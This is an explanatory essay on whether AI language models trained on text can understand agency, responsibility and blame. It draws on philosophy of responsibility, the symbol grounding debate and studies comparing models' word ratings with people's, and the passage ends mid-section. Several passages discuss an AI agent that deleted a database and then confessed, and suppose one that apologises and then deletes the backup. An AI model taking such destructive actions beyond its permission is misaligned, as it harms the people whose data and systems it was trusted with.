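# Whether AI systems trained on text can understand agency and responsibility without experience of acting

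## What the question asks

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer questions and complete tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. A great deal of the training text is about people doing things and answering for them, in court reports, novels, apologies and family arguments, and the models write fluently on the same subjects. In 2026 an AI agent (a language model connected to software that it can operate) deleted a database and then wrote a confession.

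A person who writes a confession has normally done things before and had to face someone afterwards. The core of a language model's training contains only other people's accounts of such experiences. Whether the model can understand agency and responsibility depends on what else its training includes and on how one defines "agency", "responsibility" and "understand".

### How developers train a language model

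In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed them to the network in order. At each position *t*, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token that came next in the text. The loss depends only on the probability the network gave that token, and it is small when that probability is high. It does not measure truth or kindness, though a network that tracks who did what in a court judgment will probably predict the last paragraph better than one that does not.

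The result is a pretrained model, which continues whatever text a user starts. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, describes such models as general-purpose backbones with extensive knowledge, which developers then adapt to particular uses.

Post-training adapts the model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on example answers. Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, generally follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides reinforcement learning by the source of the reward. The reward may come from human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to score well with that network. Direct preference optimisation skips the second network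 and trains the model on the comparisons themselves. The reward may instead come from a check on the outcome. The model attempts a problem several times, a program tests whether each answer is correct or the code runs, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. According to the guide, this is the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Developers have since extended it to tasks without an exact answer by having a verifier mark each attempt against a rubric, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

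*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes each of these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the recipe without the rewards for checked outcomes. This training used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, on subjects from everyday chat to mathematics.

"Trained on text" is a fair description of pretraining, leaving aside the images and sound that many developers add. It also roughly fits fine-tuning and preference training, where the model still learns from what others wrote or preferred. It is a poor description of training on checked outcomes, in which the model produces something and is changed according to whether it works. *PivotRL* (2026) describes one such method, used to post-train the model Nemotron-3-Super for work with tools, code and web pages. How much of this training counts as acting depends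 on the method. PivotRL starts from recorded demonstrations and rewards single turns within them, which falls short of making the model deal with the later consequences of its actions. Still, this part of training is becoming more important. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

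This mixture of training methods makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a finished chatbot judges blame well, the ability might come from the pretraining text, from example answers about blame, or from trial and error. Models with published intermediate versions help researchers separate these sources. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares versions of Olmo 3 built from the same pretrained model: one trained further for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning without example answers.

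### Agency, responsibility and blame

Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car. The driver brakes, the brakes fail, and the car kills the child. In one version, a garage had serviced the car the month before, and no mechanic could have found the fault. In the other, the driver had skipped the service, and a mechanic would have found the worn part. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discusses a truck driver in much the same two situations in *Moral Luck*.

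Agency is the capacity to bring things about by acting for goals or reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes a looser sense in which anything that causes a change, including the brakes, can count as an agent. The driver is an agent in the stricter sense because the driver, unlike the brakes, acts for reasons. On the standard philosophical view, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. The driver hits the child unintentionally, but this is still something the driver does, because it is part of (or results from) intentionally driving to work. The encyclopedia also allows for simpler agents that act without human-like beliefs or desires.

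Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act or omission brought about an outcome. The driver has some causal responsibility in both versions, since the car would not have hit the child if the driver had stayed at home. Skipping the service also contributed to the outcome, but only because a mechanic would have found the fault. If the mechanic would have missed it, skipping the service would have been just as careless but would have made no difference to the outcome.

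A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome when they are properly answerable for it, given what they controlled, knew and intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from causal responsibility with the case of a man who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is answerable for it. Few people would hold a toddler answerable for releasing a handbrake, either. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart based answerability on the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on one's action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. Both drivers have these capacities, but only the one who skipped the service had an occasion to use them.

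Even this simple pair of cases has no agreed answer. Nagel points out that the negligent driver has little to reproach himself with if no child appears, but much more if he kills one, although his negligence is the same and he can't control the child's movements. Kant held that this kind of luck should make no difference to moral judgement, but in ordinary judgement it plainly does. A test that marks a language model wrong for siding with Kant would therefore measure its agreement with ordinary judgement rather than its understanding of responsibility.

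Blame is criticism of an agent for a wrong, and it depends on the agent's intention, knowledge, capacity, obligations and excuses. Stafford (2015), in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, summarises a model by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues of how people come to blame someone. They notice a bad event, identify an agent who caused it, and then consider whether the agent meant it, ought to have prevented it and could have done so. People consider excuses late in this process. If a driver missed a vehicle service because of a week in hospital, people may still hold the driver responsible but assign less blame. This is why *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives models separate tasks for responsibility and for blame.

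The everyday word "blame" is looser than the definition. An accident investigator who says "I blame the brakes" is only naming a cause. Chislenko argues in *Causal Blame* that when the target is a person, even the speaker can find it hard to tell whether "I blame the driver" names a cause or expresses reproach. The text used to train a model contains both uses of the word.

Philosophers also disagree about what blame is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts the theories into four groups, which identify blame with a judgement about the person, an emotion such as resentment, a desire or changed attitude towards the relationship, or a function such as protest. A system without feelings might be able to blame someone if blame is a judgement, but if blame is resentment, such a system can at most describe blame.

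### What "understanding responsibility" may mean

In the most modest sense, understanding responsibility means using the words correctly, such as calling one driver unlucky and another negligent, and applying neither word to the brakes. Agreement with competent speakers on familiar cases is evidence of this understanding. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models such questions about patients who drank, smoked, took drugs or ate badly, and found that models attributed responsibility for the behaviour much as people did. Models without extended reasoning attributed notably less responsibility than people did for the resulting disease, which is a more morally loaded question. Agreement may overstate a model's understanding, because people have written for decades about whether smokers are at fault, and the model may be repeating a common opinion.

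Drawing the right inferences in new cases is more demanding. A model that can do this should change its verdict when relevant facts change and keep it otherwise. If the garage stamped the service book without touching the car, blame should move towards the garage, but the car's colour should make no difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports how often models changed their verdict on who was at fault when accounts of personal conflicts were altered. Verdicts against the other party changed in 8.9% of cases, verdicts against the narrator in 29.8%, and verdicts of "no one at fault" in 54.0%. These changes seem to show poor inference, although some of the alterations added admissions by the narrator, which can be a good reason to change a verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because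 negative distractors made models disapprove more of other people's behaviour even though the added material had no bearing on the case.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal components. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 73 pairs of sentences that end in "is morally". In every model, copying the output of certain components from one sentence of a pair into the other shifted the moral answer. These components might be responding to moral content, to evaluation of any kind, or only to cue words, so the study used control sentences to distinguish these possibilities. One control set expresses evaluations with hardly any moral content. Annotators rated it 0.2 for morality on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral sentences.

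Drawing correct inferences about agency and responsibility does not show that a system's words refer to real acts and agents. The system could work out who is to blame in every story and have no connection to anyone outside the stories. This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols can be about anything if they are explained only by other symbols. Verdicts on written cases cannot settle the question, because those cases supply everything in words. A more relevant test would keep the wording the same and vary the facts, for instance by checking whether a model's statement "I deleted the file" depends on whether the file is gone. Interpreting even a good result would require a theory of reference.

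Finally, understanding responsibility can mean appreciating why it matters. The philosopher Gary Watson complained that some theories turn people who blame into "moral clerks" who record faults from a detached standpoint. Such a clerk could classify both drivers correctly and see no reason to care about the difference. Nagel's faultless driver, by contrast, feels terrible even though he has nothing to blame himself for. Behaviour is weak evidence of whether a model has this appreciation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found that models which judged patients' responsibility much as humans do then refused to act on that judgement in healthcare decisions. The judgement may mean nothing to them, but post-training may well have taught them that care should not depend on fault, a view many doctors hold.

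### Understanding responsibility and bearing it

Being answerable is different from understanding answerability. Fourie (2026) observes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* that corporations can be liable in their own name. If the driver works for a haulage company and the family sues, the court can hold the company liable without asking whether the company, as distinct from its staff, understands anything. Conversely, a bright twelve-year-old in the passenger seat may be able to explain exactly why the skipped service matters, yet the law does not hold children accountable in the way it holds adults. Hart's two conditions support the same distinction, since a person may grasp every relevant consideration and lack the power to act on it.

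Both separations have been defended for AI systems. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* grants that language models can reason, but warns against inferring that anyone answerable stands behind the reasoning. It argues that the two always went together in the past, so nobody had reason to check. One reply adds that a model cannot make amends, pay a penalty or persist as one coherent thing. Those are reasons to deny that a model can bear responsibility, but a being that could do none of them might still understand responsibility well. Fourie allows for AI systems to be legal agents without assuming that they are moral agents. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* favors shifting moral responsibility to designers, developers and users, which one can accept regardless of what one thinks the models understand.

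### Two short answers

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) gives a short version of the view that a language model merely imitates. On this view, training a model to predict the next token encodes regularities in how people use language, but not truth or meaning, so the model recognises patterns without grasping what the words mean. The paper is mainly about bearing responsibility, but it ties this to understanding, because it says a responsible agent must take its actions as its own and understand their moral significance. The imitation view is strong when applied to blame. The people who wrote the apologies and accusations in the training text had hurt someone or had a grievance, and they used the words to deal with it. A network that predicts those words gets a record of how people did this, but has never had a wrong or grievance of its own to deal with.

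The argument's conclusion does not follow from the training objective, because an objective determines what training rewards but not what the network learns to compute to earn that reward. The argument's description of training is also out of date as a general account, because it covers pretraining but omits the stage in which models generate their own attempts and are updated based on the results.

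The rival answer is that the concepts are relational and public, so language can convey them. Negligence, for example, depends on who owed what to whom, what they could have known and which excuses hold. People settle these questions publicly, largely by talking and writing, rather than by inspecting a private sensation. A judge can sentence an arsonist without having committed arson. A witness can put every consideration in Malle's model of blame into words. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that one can judge a person blameworthy without blaming them, so at least the judgement does not require the feeling of blame.

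Blame is public, but that doesn't settle whether understanding it requires taking part. Strawson, whose work started much of the modern debate, located blame in relationships that people are already in. Coates and Tognazzini quote his list of them in *The Contours of Blame*, which includes family, colleagues, lovers, and chance parties to a transaction. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) starts from a similarly public account of language, in which speakers keep score of what they and others have committed themselves to. It reaches a conclusion close to the imitation view, that people score a language model's outputs but the model does no scorekeeping of its own.

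## Whether a system that has met only words can mean anything by them

The two short answers disagree about whether a system can learn the meaning of a word such as "fault" from language alone. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about this decades before chatbots, and most current positions are replies to one argument from 1990.

### The dictionary regress

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. As a second language this is merely very hard. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it, because they already have a first language and know a good deal about the world. As a first language, Harnad thinks it is impossible. The learner looks up one meaningless shape, finds several more, looks those up too, and never arrives at anything that isn't a shape. Applied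 to a language model, the argument runs as follows:

1. A word can get its meaning for a system from links to other words, or from a link to something other than words.
2. Links between words can pass meaning on, but they cannot create it.
3. A model trained only on text has only links between words.
4. Therefore the model's words mean nothing to it, whatever they mean to its readers.

Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas a language model calculates with vectors, lists of numbers adjusted in training. Using vectors makes little difference by itself. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes such a model as relating numbers only to other numbers, just as the earlier programs related symbols only to other symbols, but argues that the model can overcome this limit. Training on text far richer than a dictionary doesn't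 help either. Harnad's reply, *Vector Grounding?* (2023), argues that definitions are circular and remain so however long or complete they are.

Premise 2 still allows many words to be learned from other words. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned from experience to recognise horses and stripes can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could then recognise a zebra on first seeing one. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) generalises this: the regress stops if the learner already understands enough of the defining words. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words that takes, and in his 2023 reply Harnad puts the number at around 1,000. The rest of the dictionary could be learned from definitions, but those 1,000 words would need direct grounding, which for Harnad means that the learner can recognise and handle the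 things they name.

"Fault" is unlikely to be among the 1,000 words. In Harnad's theory, a person recognises a horse by sensory features that reliably separate horses from everything else, and fault has no such features. The two crashes described earlier could look identical on film, although only one driver had skipped the service. "Cause" is a slightly better candidate, since people can watch a ball break a window, but they can't see what would have happened if it had missed. Judges can't perceive fault either, so perceiving it can't be a requirement for meaning something by the word.

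Defining "fault" through simpler words, as Harnad does with "zebra", leaves the question of what gives those simpler words their meaning. The definition might be that she did it, it hurt someone, she could have done otherwise, and she ought to have. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the meaning of "and" or "or" lies entirely in its relations to other expressions, so some of the joining words may need nothing from outside language. But a child has pushed things over, and been pushed over, long before being able to define "do", "hurt" or "make", and these look like the kind of word that Harnad's 1,000 would contain. "Ought" is harder to place, because it is neither a logical word nor a name for anything visible. Children presumably learn it partly by being told off and by telling others off, which is experience of taking part in something rather than of perceiving it. So if links between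 words cannot create meaning, they cannot give "blame" and "fault" their meaning either, even though these are words about relations.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of the argument for language models, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail when a castaway asks about objects it has never perceived, for instance how to build a coconut catapult. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

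1. To know what a message means is to know what its sender intends to communicate.
2. The octopus has only the messages and the patterns in them.
3. Patterns in messages do not reveal what the senders intend.
4. Therefore the octopus does not learn what the messages mean, and its replies will sooner or later go wrong.

Contrary to the prediction, Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they changed the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Without the predicted failure, the argument depends largely on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing, and a reader who doesn't share it has little reason to accept the conclusion.

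A question about fault is a better test than one about coconuts. Suppose one castaway lit a signal fire last night, got no answer, and now asks the other whose fault that was. The octopus has overheard enough quarrels to reply, "Mine, I fell asleep." The reply is fitting, but the octopus would send it whether or not anyone fell asleep. Now suppose the castaway asks who damaged the cable. The octopus did, and only the octopus knows this. But a reply built from patterns in the castaways' messages will be whatever a castaway would say, perhaps that there was a storm. The octopus has plenty of experience of acting, but nothing connects that experience to the word "I" or the word "damaged", so if meaning requires experience, having experience is not enough.

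*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* also defends the first premise, that meaning depends on intention. It starts from the fact that one expression can mean different things on different occasions, and holds that only the speaker's intention settles which meaning is correct. It extends this to all expressions and concludes that language models' outputs have no meaning, because the models lack the necessary attitudes. "I blame the driver" illustrates the starting point, since it can state a cause or express reproach. But "blame" already has both meanings in English, and intention only chooses between them. If nobody intended either, the sentence would seem to be ambiguous rather than meaningless. Extending the claim to all expressions needs a further argument that shared conventions cannot supply those meanings without the speaker's intention.

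### Meaning from relations between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject Harnad's second premise, that links between words cannot create meaning. They argue that a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, or how the internal state for that concept relates to other internal states. A network could have the right relations however it acquired them, so nobody can show that a model's words lack meaning by pointing to its training text or objective. One would have to examine how its internal states are related.

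The word "fault" fits this account especially well. Knowing the word is largely knowing that fault calls for an apology, that a good excuse reduces it, that two people can share it, and that a storm can't be at fault. If conceptual role is all there is to meaning, a model that has learned these relations from text means roughly what people mean by "fault", and it doesn't need experience of acting to do so.

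Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, and nothing inside a network determines which of them fits the actual world. Blame and credit show how this could happen. Both go to an agent for an outcome, and both depend on what the agent intended, what they could have done and how much was luck. If blame is swapped with credit, harm with benefit, resentment with gratitude and punishment with reward, much of the network stays the same. Some differences remain. People ask for an excuse after an injury but seldom after a present, so a model can learn from text which cluster of words is which. But it can't learn from such patterns alone that one of the clusters is about things that hurt, unless "hurt" already means something to it. So even a theory designed to do without contact with the world has trouble accounting for "hurt".

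A defender of conceptual role can point to evidence that models arrange colour words in a way that resembles the arrangement of colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière review this evidence but still think resemblance is not enough, because it is easy to find some mapping between any two sets of things. A theory of conceptual role explains competent use of "fault" well, but it cannot explain on its own why the word is about fault.

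### Meaning borrowed from other people

Other replies deny Harnad's third premise, that a text-trained model has only links between words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this view, admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which it did. The training text consists of words that people have used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer too, even though the model has had no contact with those things.

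"Negligence" works much like "elm". Most people can't define it precisely, but they still mean negligence by it because lawyers and courts use the word in an established way. Ordinary moral fault has no such experts, and people disagree about whether a careless driver who happens to hurt no one is less at fault than one who hurts someone. That needn't stop a speaker from borrowing the meaning of "fault" from others, since people who disagree about fault are presumably disagreeing about the same thing.

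A more serious question is what it takes to belong to the community. A parrot that squawks "elm" got the sound from people who were referring to elms, but few people would say it refers to them. If Putnam differs from the parrot because he intends to use the word as others do, the inherited-reference account needs the same intentions that Bender and Koller said were missing. If he differs because he can use the word competently in conversation, language models are much closer to him than to the parrot.

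Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid the question by giving conditions for reference that do not mention intentions:

1. An internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying the information was useful.
2. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so the states of a text-trained model can carry information about the world at second hand.
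3. Training selects some of those states because they carry that information.
4. Therefore some internal states of language models refer to things outside language.

The selection requirement is there to make error possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it. Evolution selected certain cells in the visual cortex because they detect edges, so one of these cells misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

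Coelho Mollo and Millière support the claim about second-hand information by pointing out that most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Harnad, who says he only skimmed their paper, replies that indirect grounding works because the learner has grounded other words directly. Someone who reads about uranium has handled stones and metal. The uranium example shows that any single word can be meaningful to someone who has had no direct contact with what it names, which Harnad accepts, but it does not show that all words can be at once. In a later blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they regard it as a difference in how internal states come to refer. That is a reasonable answer to the question of what a model's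 words are about, but Harnad is asking what the words mean to the model, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expressly make no claim that it understands anything.

They also doubt that sensory data would solve the problem. Suppose an implant records everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would link its word for "kick" to the look of a kick and to the muscle commands for one. But like a language model, it would still be learning from records of other people's dealings with the world. Linking a word to a sensory representation leaves open what makes that representation about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, rejects their solution but agrees that reference to things in the world is the only kind of grounding that matters here. Harnad can accept the example too,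 because he requires an ability to recognise and handle things, and a network that only predicts recordings has never had to do either.

The claim about selection fits "cause" better than "fault". Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence for it is fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers, since accuracy depends on the world. A program can check "This line caused the crash" by deleting the line and running the code again, so training on such checks could select states that track causes, at least in software. "The driver was at fault" has no comparable check. A rater compares the answer with their own opinion, so training selects states that predict raters' opinions. Such states may come close to tracking fault if fault is simply what competent judges would agree on, but if a whole community can be wrong about fault, they may track approval instead. The blog post allows that models' states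 may have contents that do not match human concepts, and a mismatch seems more likely for "fault" than for "cause".

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept Harnad's problem and deny that models solve it. They argue that models get round it by using text that people have already grounded. For a person in situation *h*, who wants to know something, they define P_human(*h*) as the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed human could draw from reliable written content. P_AI(*h*) is the set of propositions that a human interpreter reads into the model's output. The output is sound when

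P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

and any proposition outside P_human(*h*) is a hallucination. The diagram also includes an arrow for experience, which leads from a person's situation directly to the world. The model's route has no such arrow.

Floridi and colleagues point out that an output can be sound in this sense and still be false. In the mid-twentieth century, many psychiatrists blamed autism on cold mothers. If their papers had counted as reliable content at the time, a model that repeated the accusation would not have been hallucinating. A mother could at least have compared the literature with what she had seen at home, but the model would have had nothing else to compare it with.

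### What each view must accept about "I am to blame"

The software agent mentioned earlier deleted a database and wrote a confession. Centuries of use had established what "to blame" meant, but not what the agent's "I" referred to. In the training text, "I" referred to whoever was writing or speaking, so it has to refer to something new each time a model uses it. None of the theories can explain the confession by treating it as one more sentence from the training text.

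On Harnad's view, the confession means something to the owner of the database and nothing to the agent, even if every word is true. He allows that a robot able to recognise and handle things as people do might mean what it says. But the agent did find and delete real files, so he must either say that its commands are only more symbols, or accept that "file" and "delete" have some direct grounding for the agent while "hurt" has none. Those who think that meaning requires intention have to say that the owner learned who deleted the database from a meaningless string, much as people learn a tree's age from its rings.

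If meaning is conceptual role, the agent can mean "I am to blame" whether or not it deleted anything. People can mean a false confession too, so this is not an objection to the view. It is harder to decide how much the role includes. Someone who admits fault normally tries to repair the damage and takes more care next time. If these connections are part of the meaning, an agent that apologises for a deletion and then deletes the backup means at most part of what a person would mean by the same apology.

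On the inherited-reference account, "to blame" refers to whatever English speakers use it to refer to, and "I" refers to the speaker. The account then needs an explanation of who the speaker is. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the related question of whether content belongs to the underlying model, a planning module, or the whole loop of model and tools. The answer affects whether the confession is true, because the same weights may be running in thousands of other conversations in which nobody has deleted anything.

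Their own account makes the meaning of a confession depend on the system's training history. If training selected a state because it carried information about the system's own mistakes, the confession may be about a mistake. If training rewarded apologies that calmed annoyed users, the state behind the same sentence may be tracking annoyance. They have to accept that two models could write identical confessions with different contents, and that no reader could tell them apart from the wording. For Floridi and colleagues, the reader supplies the meaning, but the text that people have already grounded doesn't record what this agent did last night, so the reader needs the server log to find out.

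*Asymmetric Communication* takes the strictest view, because it treats taking on a commitment as a position in a practice rather than an ability. Someone who says "I am to blame" commits themselves to something only if others can challenge them, impose sanctions, and hold them to the consequences. Its author, Enzo Fenoglio, says no behavioural evidence could show that a system occupies such a position, although he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. He must therefore accept that an agent which noticed its own mistake, reported it truthfully and restored every file would still not have taken the blame, however much experience of acting it had.

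## How much of human experience can be learned from text

A model learns the sentence "I am to blame" from the writing of people who had reasons to say it, whatever the model means by it. Researchers can measure how much the model has learned about such people without first agreeing on a theory of meaning.

### Why predicting a text involves modelling its writer

Suppose a driver's statement to the police begins, "I only looked down for a second." To predict the rest, it helps to know things the statement hasn't yet said: that the driver has probably hit something, wants to seem less at fault, and may be about to mention how dark the road was. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting text leads language models to form rough, partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

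Andreas describes writing in three steps. A writer with beliefs *B* and desires *D* comes from some population, forms an intention *I* to communicate something, and produces an utterance *U*:

(B, D) ~ p_agent, then I ~ p_intention(· | B, D), then U ~ p_utterance(· | I).

A language model is trained only on text. But a writer's beliefs and aims shape the whole document, so a model that estimates them from the beginning will predict the end better than one that doesn't.

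Andreas demonstrated this with a toy encyclopedia. Its A-type authors believe one set of propositions, its B-type authors believe another, and its O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes, without identifying the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and then had it generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, which is close to the equal mixture in the training data. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

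The network learned without being told that there were three kinds of author. It had no view of its own about which propositions were true, and Andreas says that the network as a whole is not an agent with something to communicate.

Real text gives similar results, at least for simple attitudes. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value separated favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

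A model trained to predict text can learn only about the parts of experience that affect what people write. A driver who has hit a child may show guilt by explaining at length or asking about the child's parents, and detecting that guilt helps the model predict the driver's words. The model can learn how guilt feels only to the extent that people describe the feeling or write differently because of it. Andreas acknowledges that his three steps leave out emotion, and he calls the representations found so far narrow slices that serve particular tasks. The models of the time also lost track of the writer. Given a story about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, one version of GPT-3 added that she always made it for them in childhood.

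### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth have to learn about colour much as a language model does, from what others say, and they learn a good deal. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and can make causal inferences about colour. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. People can explain why a stop sign has to be conspicuous, but there is usually no reason for a mug to be blue. Fault is more like the colour of a stop sign, because people constantly give reasons for saying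 that someone is or isn't at fault.

Blind and sighted people also differ in what they know about how things look and how they use that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but the blind participants did not use colour when asked to sort the same foods into groups.

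These studies show that people can know a lot about colour without seeing it, but not that sight contributes nothing to what sighted people know. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes the claim that sensory simulation is necessary for a piece of knowledge from the weaker claim that it contributes when available. Blind people may acquire the same knowledge in another way. Their brains do develop differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that the occipital lobe, which handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind.

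Blind people have their other senses and a lifetime of doing things. A blind child can learn what "large" means by walking around a car, and then apply the word to elephants. In Harnad's terms, blind people's colour words rest on other words that are directly grounded, whereas a text-trained model may have no such words. No human has learned about action only from being told about it. Even people born without limbs move other parts of their bodies and get other people to do things. The evidence from blindness therefore makes it plausible that text can fill one gap in experience, but it is much weaker evidence that text can make up for having no experience at all.

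### Ratings of words

A language model comes closer to that extreme case. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 English words by people and by four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the scales covered qualities not directly about the senses or movement, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. Six more measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head.

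The models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. The main change was that the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word, because ChatGPT kept replying that it had no body and couldn't experience anything. The results therefore measure knowledge of what people report, and a perfect score would not show that a model had experienced anything.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the study, reports correlations between the models' rankings of words and people's, where 1 means the rankings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. On the scales not tied to the senses or movement, the median correlation was 0.64 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4. On the sensory and motor scales, it was 0.35 and 0.57. For how good or bad a word's meaning was, both models' correlations exceeded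 0.90, but for actions with the foot or leg they were only 0.38 and 0.58.

In the journal version, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agrees with an individual person less well than another person does. They found no credible evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. In a separate analysis of how words relate to one another, the OpenAI models clearly agreed least with people on movement, while the Google models agreed about equally poorly on the senses and movement.

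One of the non-sensorimotor scales, dominance, is close to agency. It measures how much control a word makes a person feel. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, close to the 0.69 between two separate sets of human ratings. GPT-4's ratings therefore matched people's almost as well as other people's did on which words go with feeling in control, but they were much less accurate on which words go with using one's legs. This may be because people often write about having and losing control but seldom about what their legs are doing.

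Xu and colleagues suggest that the weakness on movement may arise because people rarely describe it, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. The first explanation implies that the right text could make up much of the shortfall, and a later experiment gives it some support. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They compared which words were similar according to the model's ratings and according to people's. Training raised the correlation between the two patterns from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved on English words for movement, from 0.105 to 0.345, without having a body.

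However, the model may have learned something rather narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained it on multiple-choice questions about the senses instead, its ratings hardly improved. If training on ratings had only brought out knowledge the model already had, the questions might have brought out more of it too. The model may have learned mainly how people use a rating scale, and the ratings it learned from were given by people with bodies.

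Adding images to the training seemed to help in the original study. The correlation for vision was 0.27 for GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, and 0.76 for GPT-4, which also learned from images. GPT-4 improved more on scales that were more closely related to vision. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models, but only about 26% between the Google models. The models in each pair also differ in ways the companies have not disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on more than 1,700 questions about sensory knowledge and found no significant advantage for those trained on images. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, yet Wu and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.08 for vision before they gave it extra training. The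 evidence that images help is therefore mixed, and learning from images would not give a model experience of acting. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) add in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains, so it is hard to tell what any other source contributes.

### What models leave out when nobody asks

Rating scales specify what the model should consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also tested what models produce when they can choose what to mention. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked them to list, as spontaneously as possible, four associations, situations or properties for each. A 2018 study had asked people to do the same.

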